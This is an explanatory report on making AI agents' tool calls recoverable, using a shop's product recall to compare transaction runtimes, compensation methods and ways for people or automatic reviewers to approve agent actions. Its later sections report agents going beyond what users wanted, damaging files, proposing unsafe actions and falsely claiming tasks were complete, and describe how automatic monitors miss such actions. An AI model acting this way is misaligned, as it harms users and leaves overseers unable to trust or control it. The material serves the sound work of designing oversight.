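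| Whole-workflow lock | Lets one agent at a time do its entire task | Not tested | Not tested | 81% | 62% |
| Lock, log and rollback | Locks resources, logs changes and reverses them on failure | 3% | 0 | 70% | 24% |
| Saga compensation | Runs calls at once and offsets them after a failure | 7% | 400 | 68% | 24% |
| No protection | Runs calls at once | 0% | 500 | 67% | 17% |

In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 attempted 30 tasks from the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The test program gave each call a 30% chance of failing. Some calls failed before the tool acted, some after it had acted but before it reported back, and others timed out or ran twice. Compensating actions could fail too. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicates or unrepaired changes.

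Atomix completed 17 tasks and checkpoint replay 16, far more than the rest. In a larger comparison at a 10% fault rate, they succeeded in 58.8% and 53.5% of 114 trials, a difference still small enough to be due to chance. Atomix completed six of ten tasks in a smaller run without faults, so even heavy faults may have lowered its success rate only slightly.

Atomix's large lead over the other methods depends on the kind of fault. It helped most when a tool had acted but its reply was lost, as with the refund that timed out. With only that fault, at a 10% rate, Atomix completed 63% of tasks, compared with 57% for checkpoint replay and 20–43% for the others. When the only fault was that calls ran twice, the unprotected agent completed 73% and Atomix 67%. When faults came in bursts, the unprotected agent completed 60% and Atomix 67%. On two other benchmarks, in which agents operated websites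 and a desktop computer, the method that combines a lock, a log and rollback came within ten percentage points of Atomix. The 30% fault rate was deliberately chosen as a stress test and is not an estimate of how often real services fail.

### Tests with agents competing for the same order

In the second group of experiments, four agents had conflicting tasks on one retail order. Some tried to cancel it while others tried to change its delivery address, and each paused to plan between reading the order and writing to it. Without protection, the agents made about five conflicting changes per run. Locking the order during each call barely helped, because the agents didn't hold the lock while planning. With Atomix, there were no conflicts in 100 runs.

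Two simpler methods also prevented every conflict. One locked the whole workflow, which added an average wait of 112 milliseconds. Agents had to wait even when they were working on different orders, and the wait grew from 45 milliseconds with four agents to about 2.4 seconds with 64. The other, the optimistic check, involved no waiting but rejected outdated changes. In a version with a real model, it rejected three per run with four agents and seven with eight. After each rejection, the agent has to redo its work or give up.

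When Mohammadi and colleagues removed either the recording of reads or the version check from Atomix, conflicts returned to nearly five per run. Moving the frontier too early let transactions commit out of order in all 200 trials. When the frontier never moved, nothing committed. The guarantees also depend on what the adapters declare. When adapters named too few resources, conflicts appeared in 66 of 200 trials. The coordinating software and the adapters therefore need as much testing as Atomix.

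### Emails that should never have gone out

In their third experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues tested the step that matters most for the shop's emails. A workflow queued an email and then had to abort for one of five reasons: a tool failed, a call timed out, an agent had read outdated data, a check at commit refused the transaction, or the agent had tried several plans in parallel and chosen a different one. Each method went through 100 trials per reason, which gave it 500 chances to send an email it should have stopped.

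Atomix sent no unwanted emails. Saga compensation sent 400, because it runs each call immediately and can't take back an email. Checkpoint replay sent 200, all when it reran earlier calls after tool failures and timeouts. Only the refusal at commit prevented the unwanted emails. In a separate set of 500 trials, every method delivered all the emails it was supposed to send, so Atomix didn't get its result by blocking everything.

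When the experimenters deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 emails. The mechanism for holding calls still worked, but because of the wrong class it wasn't applied to these emails. For the shop, one wrong line in an adapter could remove most of the protection.

A result of 0 in 500 doesn't prove that the leak rate is zero. If each trial had a probability *p* of leaking, the chance of seeing no leaks would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. A 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is the value of *p* that satisfies

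(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.74%.

A system that leaked, on average, one email per 135 aborted transactions would still have a 2.5% chance of leaking none in this test.

Even that calculation covers only chance variation within the test. The 500 trials repeated five kinds of abort, and software that handles one kind correctly once will usually do so every time. A sixth kind could leak every time, and repeating the first five more times wouldn't reveal it. The count also excludes emails sent before the adapter records the call, and Atomix can't stop messages that an agent sends without going through an adapter.

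### Where simpler methods do as well

In the combined test, which included all these difficulties, four agents worked on two disputed orders. Each agent read an order, paused to plan, changed the order and sent an irreversible confirmation. The test program injected faults between the change and the confirmation.

Atomix had the most clean runs, but the optimistic check, the whole-workflow lock and try-confirm-cancel were all within five percentage points of it, and chance could explain the differences. In a smaller test of 30 runs with a real model, try-confirm-cancel had 93% clean runs and Atomix had 90%. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore argue for Atomix on the basis of its lower overhead. It avoids the waiting that a lock causes and the work that an optimistic check rejects, and it needs less code for each tool than try-confirm-cancel.

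The first of these savings is small for a shop. The lock added 96 milliseconds in the combined test, and a customer won't notice if a recall email arrives a tenth of a second later. The difference was larger with a real model. Agents waited 1.7 seconds per run with the lock and 0.6 with Atomix, because the lock blocked every other agent while one agent's model was running.

Whether Atomix or try-confirm-cancel needs less code depends on the number of tools. Atomix needs about 500 lines to manage transactions and 17 more for each tool, while try-confirm-cancel needs 115 lines and about 50 more for each tool. Try-confirm-cancel is therefore shorter for fewer than about 12 tools, and Atomix is shorter for more. A shop with three tools would write about 551 lines for Atomix and 265 for try-confirm-cancel, while one with 100 tools would write about 2,200 and 5,115. Both methods can prevent unwanted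 emails, so a small shop might reasonably choose try-confirm-cancel, which is simpler.

Atomix is also still a prototype that runs in a single process on one computer. Running it across several machines would require them to agree on every frontier, and nobody has built a way for them to do that.

### Why two irreversible calls can't go out as one

A shop that keeps no card details has to treat refunds as irreversible and hold them along with the emails. The runtime then has two calls to release at commit, and the second may fail after the first has gone out. Email servers have no "prepare" step, so the runtime can't confirm in advance that both calls will succeed. Sagas and the optimistic check have the same limitation.

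Atomix retries the failed call a limited number of times, then stops and records which calls went out and which didn't. It releases held calls in the order in which it recorded them, so the shop should make sure that the refund is recorded before the email. If the email then fails, the customer has the money and the shop can send the message later. If the email went first and the refund failed, the shop would have promised a refund it hadn't made. More generally, the first call should be the one that does the least harm on its own.

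Smaller transactions also help because, like smaller batches, they contain fewer calls. A transaction for one order has two calls that could fail on release, while a single transaction for all 20 orders would have 40.

Another disadvantage of holding a refund is that the agent has no reference number from the payment service until the transaction commits, only a message that the refund is queued. If the email has to include that number, the runtime must fill it in after the refund goes out.

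### Checking the content before the commit

Atomix controls when effects become final, but it doesn't check whether they are correct. Mohammadi and colleagues gave it 22 transactions with invalid content, and it committed all of them. With a suitable check added before the commit, it committed none. For the recall, such a check could compare the products in each order with the original recall notice to catch the misread product code. The two mistaken emails would then stay in the queue, but the refunds would already have gone out unless the shop held them too.

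*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) builds a check of this kind into every step of a data-analysis agent. The agent first explores the data with read-only code, then writes and runs its analysis, and then validates the result. If validation fails, the system retries up to twice. It keeps failed attempts out of the agent's memory and working files so that later steps don't build on them.

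During validation, the system checks the run for errors, has a language model review the work, and tests whether the code is based on evidence. For the last test, a small model estimates the code's probability with and without the findings from the exploration. If the findings barely change that probability, the agent may have guessed, so the system retries.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the system scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0%, both using the same Qwen3.5 model. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the system's lead shrank to 3.2 points (77.4% against 74.2%), and the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61. When Sun and colleagues let failed attempts stay in the memory and files, the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. Scores in that group varied widely between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

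These experiments tested analysis, where a failed attempt wastes only time and computing. Sun and colleagues intend their transactions to cover external actions too, but they tested no irreversible ones. If the shop's agent validated a refund only after issuing it, each retry could send the customer more money. The shop would need to validate the proposed refund before letting the runtime release it.

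## Undoing a batch that fails part-way

A runtime can hold an email until the refund has gone through, but it has to let some calls take effect at once because later calls need their results. When a later call fails, the shop has to decide which of the earlier ones to undo, in what order, and whether the agent or ordinary code should do it.

### Going back or pressing on

The saga comes with a simple rule for going back. Call the steps *T*₁ to *Tₙ* and their compensating actions *C*₁ to *Cₙ*. If every step succeeds, the system runs

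*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ*.

If it can't get past step *j*, it runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, latest first:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

Garcia-Molina and Salem wanted the database system to guarantee one of these two outcomes, so that it never leaves a saga partly done without compensating for the completed steps. The second sequence has no compensating action for the failed step because each step in a database saga is itself a transaction, so a failed step leaves nothing to undo. A tool call that fails may still have taken effect, which becomes a problem when a refund times out.

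*Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace's survey of the theory, describes how a system prepares to recover from a failure. The designer pairs each action with a compensating action. When an action succeeds, the system stores its compensation in case something fails later. The system runs the stored compensations if the task fails and discards them if it succeeds. If a compensation itself fails, the system may have to notify a person.

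A compensation can involve more than reversing the original action. In the survey's example of an online bookshop, the compensation for taking a book out of stock raises the stock count again and emails the customer. To cancel a delivery, the bookshop first checks whether the courier can still stop it. If so, it cancels the delivery and may charge a fee. Otherwise it sends an apology.

Colombo and Pace distinguish this *backward recovery* from *forward recovery*, which corrects the current state and carries on. A system can also combine the two. If it marked a save point after step *k*, it can undo only the later steps and then try them again:

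*T*₁, …, *Tₖ*, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *Cₖ*₊₁, *Tₖ*₊₁, …, *Tₙ*.

Undoing earlier steps becomes a poor option once the system has done something irreversible. Software architects use the term *pivot* for the step after which a saga can only go forward. arc42's *saga pattern*, a reference page on software design, warns that nobody can retract an email sent before the pivot. It recommends making such an action either the pivot or a step the system can keep retrying until it succeeds. This is another reason for the shop to send each order's email after the refund.

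### When the world has moved on

Others can see and act on a saga's half-finished results, so the planned compensation may no longer be appropriate by the time the shop wants to undo something.

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) addressed this problem for databases in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*. They considered the standard approach, which treated a committed transaction as permanent, unsuitable for long tasks. Their model covers a range of compensations, from a plain undo to actions designed for a single application.

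As the airline-seat example showed, undoing only the saga's own change is safer than putting back the old value. If a mistaken cancellation returned one unit to stock, the shop should subtract one from the current count.

The subtraction works because it gives the same result whether it runs before or after other sales. It fails if a person or program has already acted on the wrong figure. If the stock was zero and another customer bought the returned unit, subtracting one leaves the shop owing a product it doesn't have. If the 20 extra units caused the shop's purchasing program to skip its weekly order, correcting the count won't bring in the missing goods. The customer whose order the agent cancelled may also have bought the product again, so restoring the first order would send them two.

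A compensating action therefore needs to read the current state before it changes anything. The shop must check that the goods are still there and that the customer still wants them.

### In what order to undo parallel calls

Running the compensations latest first is easy when the steps ran one at a time, but parallel calls may finish in any order. Suppose the shop's agent requests the refund and the email for an order together, and the email goes out first. Undoing the latest step first would mean charging the card again before correcting the email, so the customer would see an unexplained charge. The email depends on the refund, because it is true only if the refund happens, so its correction should come first regardless of which call finished first.

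To state this as a rule, write *i* → *j* if call *j* used the result of call *i*, or is right only if call *i* took effect. Then

if *i* → *j*, run *Cⱼ* before *Cᵢ*.

If two calls don't depend on each other, directly or through other calls, the system can undo them in any order or at the same time. The original saga rule, which undoes the most recent step first, is a special case of undoing each step before the steps it depends on. The two orders agree when each step starts only after the steps it depends on have finished.

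Colombo and Pace's bookshop example shows how this works with parallel steps. The shop takes the books out of stock, then packs them and charges the customer at the same time, and finally books a courier. If the courier booking fails, the shop can unpack the books and refund the customer in parallel, but it should raise the stock count only after the unpacking succeeds, because the books can't be sold if it fails. If the charge fails instead, the shop has to check whether the packing had finished, since otherwise there is nothing to unpack.

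Some formal systems in the survey run all compensations in parallel, some always run them in reverse sequence, some mirror the structure of the original steps, and some let the programmer decide. Colombo and Pace found no general preference among these approaches. With an agent, it is hard for the programmer to choose in advance because the model determines the structure of the steps during the run, so the runtime has to record their dependencies as they occur.

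In the recall, the 20 orders form 20 separate chains, each running from the record change to the refund to the email. The runtime can undo all of them in three rounds, first the emails, then the refunds, then the record changes. It can also undo one chain and leave the other 19 alone, which the time order of the actions alone would not justify.

### The thirteenth refund fails

Suppose the agent changes all 20 order records, then issues the refunds one at a time. It sends each email a short time after the matching refund, and the runtime doesn't hold any emails for a check. The payment service rejects the thirteenth refund. By then the agent has made 12 refunds and sent nine emails.

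What the shop should do depends on why the refund failed. If it failed because the customer's card account has been closed, nothing else is wrong with the batch, and the runtime should send the three outstanding emails and continue with orders 14 to 20. Order 13 should stay cancelled because the product may be dangerous, and an employee can ask the customer how they would like to receive the money. Undoing the batch would take refunds away from 12 customers who are entitled to them.

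Now suppose an employee investigates the failure and finds that the agent used the wrong product code throughout, so none of the 20 orders contains the recalled product. The shop then has to undo what the agent has already done.

| Orders | What has happened | What the shop can reverse | What it can offset at a cost | What needs an apology or a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Record changed, refund made, email sent | The record | The refund, by charging the card again | An apology to each customer, and a person to help anyone who threw the product away |
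| 10–12 | Record changed, refund made | The record | The refund, by charging the card again | An explanation, because the customer will see money arrive and leave |
| 13 | Record changed, refund rejected | The record | Nothing | Nothing |
| 14–20 | Record changed | The record | Nothing | Nothing |

The runtime first has to stop the three emails that are still waiting. It can then undo the changes to each order in reverse dependency order. It sends the apology before making the new charge, so the charge doesn't surprise the customer. It restores the record last, because the warehouse might otherwise ship the order before the customer has paid for it again.

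A person will probably have to deal with some of the 12 charges. A card may be declined, and all 12 charges are less likely to succeed than any single one, as the earlier calculation with 20 refunds showed. The shop may also decide not to recover the money. If the product cost $15, letting nine annoyed customers keep both the product and the refund costs $135, which may be less than the complaints would cost. A fixed compensating action would charge them regardless, so the shop should set a threshold in advance or ask someone.

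### Letting the model organise the undoing

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses language models for most of the work of writing compensating actions and deciding when to run them.

In Chang and Geng's system, people first agree on a plan. Models then turn it into a workflow, assign each step one agent to carry it out and another to compensate for it, and decide what to log. In the paper's example, a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a $5,000 budget becomes five bookings. If a booking fails, a coordinating agent uses a dependency graph to find the other bookings affected, compensates for those in reverse order of dependency, and replans that part of the trip. A separate agent checks the results, because Chang and Geng consider models unreliable at checking their own work. People get involved again only if the system can't find a plan that satisfies the constraints.

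If a model works out the compensating actions, nobody has to write recovery code for each new workflow. But the model may invent an action that doesn't work, or pass it the wrong booking number.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four problems from REALM-Bench, a set of planning tasks, and compared it with four models of the time working alone. In one problem, a family is preparing Thanksgiving dinner when a relative's flight is delayed three hours. Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new plan that broke three constraints stated in the prompt. It left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive, and moved dinner past its deadline. Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM improved consistency and coped better with disruptions. But the dinner problem tests whether a system can revise a timetable, which is easier to undo than a payment. The models tested are also far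 behind those available now.

### Letting fixed code do the undoing

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, take the opposite approach. They work at the software company WSO2 and the University of Stuttgart. Their system, RAC, attaches to an existing agent and records every tool call in a log, first as pending and then as completed or failed. When a call fails, fixed code takes over:

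1. If the error looks temporary, it waits and tries the call again.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If that fails too, it works back through the log and compensates for every completed call.
4. It adds a report of what happened to the agent's context.

An agent that is told what was undone can adjust its remaining steps. Perera and colleagues describe a set of agents that change a customer's flight and hotel bookings and then charge a fee for the change. If the hotel change fails, RAC restores the original flight and tells the agents, so the last agent can leave out the fee.

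RAC needs a record of which tool undoes which, and where to find the arguments. For example, `cancel_flight` undoes `book_flight` and needs the confirmation number that `book_flight` returned. The developer can supply this information, or the tool's author can add it to the tool's MCP description. If neither does, a language model proposes it. A model did so in most of the published tests, so the undoing still depended partly on a model's judgement.

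Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a newer version of the benchmark used to test Atomix, and on planning tasks from REALM-Bench. They also added three tasks that each involve a failure not mentioned in the prompt. The table shows the customer-service tasks and the three added tasks, all run with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Task | Success, SagaLLM | Success, RAC | Time, SagaLLM | Time, RAC | Tokens, SagaLLM | Tokens, RAC |
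|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 97% | 97% | 76 s | 50 s | 80,000 | 77,000 |
| Retail service | 98% | 100% | 65 s | 22 s | 71,000 | 66,000 |
| Telecom service | 100% | 99% | 32 s | 58 s | 100,000 | 176,000 |
| Machine fails temporarily | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 532 s | 18 s | 71,000 | 9,000 |
| Machine fails permanently | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 202 s | 58 s | 80,000 | 76,000 |
| Third of three bookings fails | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 173 s | 74 s | 95,000 | 189,000 |

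Perera and colleagues say RAC has an advantage of 1.5 to 8 times or more in both time and tokens on complex problems. RAC was faster on every task in the table except telecom. The evidence for the token claim is weaker, since RAC used nearly twice as many tokens on two of the six tasks and about the same number on three.

The telecom result is better for RAC than it looks, because τ²-bench also counts a run as successful if the agent hands the customer over to a person without leaving a mess. SagaLLM completed only 2% of the telecom tasks itself, while RAC completed 99%, which may explain why RAC used more tokens.

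RAC's largest speedups over SagaLLM, from about 8 to 43 times, came on five planning tasks whose prompts listed the possible failures. But an ordinary agent with no recovery system also completed all 15 runs of these tasks, in about the same time as RAC, so the comparison mostly measures how much SagaLLM's advance planning slowed it down. RAC's own contribution is clearer on the three added tasks, where failures came without warning. The ordinary agent failed all nine runs of these tasks, and adding recovery instructions to its prompt helped with only one of them.

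The comparison also has weaknesses. Perera and colleagues couldn't get the published SagaLLM code to run, and its developers didn't reply when they wrote for help. They repaired the code themselves, and a different repair might have performed better. They ran each problem only three times. They also limited SagaLLM to three rounds of planning, although it did worse when they removed the limits on one task, replanning ten times and using five million tokens before giving up.

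The last task in the table is the closest to the recall. An agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs. When Perera and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, no method, including RAC, managed it in three attempts. They blame hallucination for the results that got worse with the stronger model. Three runs are far too few to compare the models, but the failures show that a log and fixed code don't guarantee a clean undo.

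### What RAC would miss in the recall

If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but they chose it because many harmless tools have no opposite, and a system that stopped when it couldn't "unprint" something would interfere with normal work.

For the shop, the assumption fails on the most important call, sending email. No tool unsends an email, so RAC would treat the nine emails as harmless, charge the 12 customers again, restore the records, and report that it had undone the batch. The classes described earlier would prevent this, because a runtime that has already recorded emails as irreversible can list the nine customers for someone to contact.

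RAC also rolls back the whole task. Perera and colleagues considered partial rollback but left it for later, partly because it is hard to add without changing the agent's code. If the shop ran the recall as one task, a failed refund to one closed card could therefore cause RAC to reverse 12 correct refunds. Making each order its own task would limit the rollback to one order.

A third problem is that the published algorithm stops the rollback and returns an error if a compensation fails. If the first attempt to charge a customer again is declined, the other 11 refunds and all the records stay as they are. Since the orders don't depend on one another, the runtime should carry on with the rest and report the one that failed.

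Even so, code that works from a log is probably the better default for the shop. The log records what happened, while a model has to reconstruct it from a long and possibly confusing context. The shop has only three tools, so an employee can check the pairs in a few minutes. A language model can draft the apologies and suggest pairs for new tools, as long as someone checks them before they are needed.

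### When nobody knows whether the refund happened

In the example so far, the payment service clearly rejected the thirteenth refund. If the request times out instead, the refund may have failed, may have gone through, or may still be in progress.

RAC's algorithm doesn't resolve this. It may treat a timeout as a temporary error and repeat the refund. If it gives up and rolls back, it compensates only for calls that the log marks as completed, so it would not reverse a refund that went through without a reply. arc42 describes a similar race, in which a charge that timed out arrives after the system has refunded it.

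An idempotency key lets the runtime repeat the request safely. The key has to identify the intended action, such as "recall refund for order 13", and the runtime should store it before the first attempt. If the model made up a new key each time, the payment service would treat every attempt as a new refund. A compensating charge needs its own key, and The Third Bit's *The Saga Pattern* requires every compensation to be idempotent and safe to retry.

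Keys expire, though, and some services don't accept them. Zhu and colleagues study what an agent can safely do in such cases. Their controller keeps a list *B* of every state that the outside services could be in. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, it updates the list to

*B*′ = {*f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* in *B*, and *a* in state *s* would produce *o*},

where *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when the controller takes action *a* in state *s*. In other words, it works out where each possible state would lead and discards those that don't match what it saw. It permits an action only if the action adds no violation, such as a duplicate payment, in any state still on the list, however unlikely that state is.

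The list for the thirteenth refund starts with three states: the request was lost, the refund went through, or the request is still in progress. Suppose the runtime asks the payment service and gets "no refund found". If the service's records are up to date, this rules out a completed refund but not one in progress, so it isn't yet safe to send another without a key. If the payment company also guarantees that every request finishes within ten minutes, the runtime can wait that long and ask again. If the answer is the same, only the lost request remains on the list, and the runtime can issue the refund.

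Without such a guarantee, the runtime might never be able to rule out that the request is still in progress. It can still process orders 14 to 20, which don't depend on order 13, and pass order 13 to a person. If the shop tries to compensate by charging a card again and that request times out, Zhu and colleagues would treat the result as another unknown outcome, not as a completed rollback.

### Tests with simulated services

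Zhu and colleagues tested these ideas on 20 invented scenarios with simulated services. Together, the scenarios had 37 possible hidden states, such as a payment that had gone through and one that hadn't. A run counted as complete only if the available evidence proved that the task had finished safely.

The study compared a planner that looks several steps ahead with three simpler methods, two of which followed fixed rules. Each of the four completed 28 of the 37 cases, while a method that just stopped completed two. The planner's simulated fees were 2% lower than those under one set of rules, but it took about 9.5 seconds to choose its actions over the whole study, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules. So the planner added very little once every method had the same evidence and the same ban on unsafe actions.

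In two further cases, the service had done what the task required but the run didn't count. In one, nobody could query the service to confirm the result. In the other, the effect came after the permission for it had expired. The shop can expect some refunds like the first case, where the money has arrived but only the customer can confirm it.

Zhu and colleagues then gave two small language models control of the recovery. Each model handled the same 29 cases twice, once with only the evidence and once with the planner's suggestion for the next action. In both conditions, a program blocked unsafe actions.

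| | Evidence only | Evidence and suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 58 | 9 | 30 |
| Actions proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims that the task was complete | 218 | 76 |

The difference in completions is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0078). Completions differed in only eight of the 19 kinds of task. Every task completed without the suggestion was also completed with it.

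The suggestions came from the planner, and the experiment didn't test whether the simpler rules would have helped the models as much. They might have, given the tie in the first study. The controller also had far more information than a real shop would, including a list of everything each service might do after each attempt. A real payment company may do something that isn't on the list, and the safety guarantee would then fail.

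The models were gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash. Larger ones would probably do better, but given only the evidence, these two proposed an unsafe action or a false claim of success far more often than a useful step. A similar agent handling the thirteenth refund could well try to send the money again or report the recall as finished. The runtime should block both until the evidence supports them.

### Restoring the agent's memory

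Restoring the agent to a saved state after a failure does not undo the earlier refunds and emails. If the agent then tries again, it may refund the same 12 customers a second time.

Idempotency keys stop exact repeats, as long as the runtime derives them from the order and the purpose. If it derives them from the full text of the request, they can fail over a small difference, since the restored agent may write "$100" where it first wrote "$100.00". No key helps if the agent takes a different action the second time and sends the 12 customers gift vouchers instead.

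The runtime therefore has to store the log of completed calls outside the agent's saved state, so that restoring that state doesn't erase the log. The runtime can then list the 12 refunds in the agent's context before continuing. It can also check each new request against the log, in case the agent overlooks them.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines rollback as restoring the agent's saved state and running a compensating action for every outside effect since that state was saved. Permission to take an action includes permission to compensate for it. Without this rule, a shop's agent that may issue refunds but not charge cards could leave the runtime unable to finish a rollback, because reversing a refund requires charging the card.

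Tallam also lists problems the design can't solve. Some effects have no compensating action, saving the agent's state takes more resources as its context grows, and undoing one agent's work is difficult when other agents have acted on the same data. The working version covers only the part that makes policy decisions, and Tallam thinks existing runtimes fall furthest short of the design on rollback.

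### How rare tested rollback is

*Always-On Agents* found that 27 of 435 works, about 6%, expose any rollback mechanism. Some of these restore an agent's internal records, some compensate for a partly finished workflow, and some undo an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. According to the survey, 27 is almost certainly too high a count for the last group, which matters most to the shop.

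Most rounds of the search looked specifically for rollback and other kinds of control over stored data, yet 269 of the works dealt with retrieving information. But the collection isn't a complete census, and the share of new works that cover rollback has grown from zero in 2023 to just under 10%.

None of the 435 works reports how often recovery from corrupted data succeeds or what it costs. Experiments by Perera and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues provide some such figures for failed calls, but only with simulated tools, so the shop will have to test its own undo procedure. arc42 recommends causing a failure at every step and checking that the saga always ends either complete or compensated. It also recommends testing what happens when a compensation arrives before the action it is meant to offset, as happens when a timed-out refund arrives late. For the recall, the shop could run both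 tests on a few invented orders, using its employees' email addresses and a test account at the payment company.

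## Deciding what reviewers approve: single calls, batches or plans

No undo procedure can unsend an email, so the shop also needs someone to review the work before it becomes final. It could ask an employee to approve each of the 60 calls, the finished batch or the plan behind it, or ask once for a standing rule that covers all recalls. The choice determines what the reviewer can see and how long they are likely to keep paying attention.

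### What a reviewer can and cannot see

Chen and colleagues, who built the Cordon runtime, give a precise account of why some reviews fail. Let *H* be everything that has happened in a task, and let π(*H*) be the part of it that a reviewer sees. Suppose *H* is safe, another history *H*′ is harmful, and

π(*H*) = π(*H*′).

The reviewer then can't reliably decide which of the two to allow, however careful they are. For example, a prompt to refund $100 for order 7 looks the same whether or not the order contains the recalled product. Giving the reviewer more information might help.

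Reviewers who approve calls one at a time can also miss a harmful combination. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that contain a secret access key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the team on duty. Each call is normal for the job, but together they may send the key to everyone in the channel.

A plan has the opposite weakness. The reviewer sees the purpose and the steps, but the agent hasn't yet chosen the arguments. Even if a plan to refund each customer the price of the product is sound, the agent may still refund $1,000 on a $100 order.

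| What the reviewer approves | Decisions during the recall | Errors they can see | Errors they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each call | 60 | A wrong amount or address in that call | A harmful combination, or an order that doesn't belong on the list |
| The finished batch, before release | 1 | A wrong total, a duplicate, or an order unlike the others | A small error in a long list |
| The plan | 1 | A misunderstood goal or a missing step | A wrong argument in a later call |
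| A standing rule | 0, unless the rule is "ask" | A kind of action the shop never wants | Anything specific to this recall |

Many approval prompts show less than they could. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever code that script contains.

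### How often people stop a dangerous command

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 commercial and open-source agent systems in April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve actions as they came up, and 14 let users write rules. Wang and colleagues argued that people are indispensable because only they know what they want, and because an attacker who can fool the agent may also fool a model that reviews it.

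Anthropic has since moved the other way, announcing in August 2026 that Claude Code would by default use "auto mode", in which a language model reviews actions in place of the user. To explain the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

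Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

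The human testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue might not explain the whole drop, because people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. An employee who approved the recall one call at a time would reach the fiftieth prompt at order 17.

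Approving single calls gives the reviewer six chances to notice the misread product code, but these chances aren't independent, because all six calls look correct for the same reason. If the reviewer first notices a problem when approving the email, the refund has already gone out.

Users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. However, a user may reject a plan because they have thought of a better approach or left something out of the request, so the higher rate doesn't show that plan reviews catch more dangerous actions.

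The experiment's results call for caution because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could erase a month of work. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it was preparing to make the default. It reports a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and people who chose different modes may have been doing different work.

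An earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), used harder cases. The automatic reviewer checked 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask the agent to clean up a set of code changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and repeated this advice in August. The advice is compatible with the 13.6% catch rate, which describes people clicking through routine prompts.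 Someone who carefully examines one important change may do much better.

The automatic reviewer would also miss the shop's main error. In the version Anthropic described in March, it sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the results that tools return or the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that planted instructions and the agent's excuses couldn't sway the decision. As a result, the reviewer can't see what order 7 contains or tell a wrong refund from a right one, so the shop needs a check that reads the orders.

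### Rules that hand the decision back

A standing rule could spare people some of these prompts. Yan tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group approved every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer that allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

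| | Approve every action | Automatic reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower under standing rules than when participants were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). This was mostly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in the standing-rules group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

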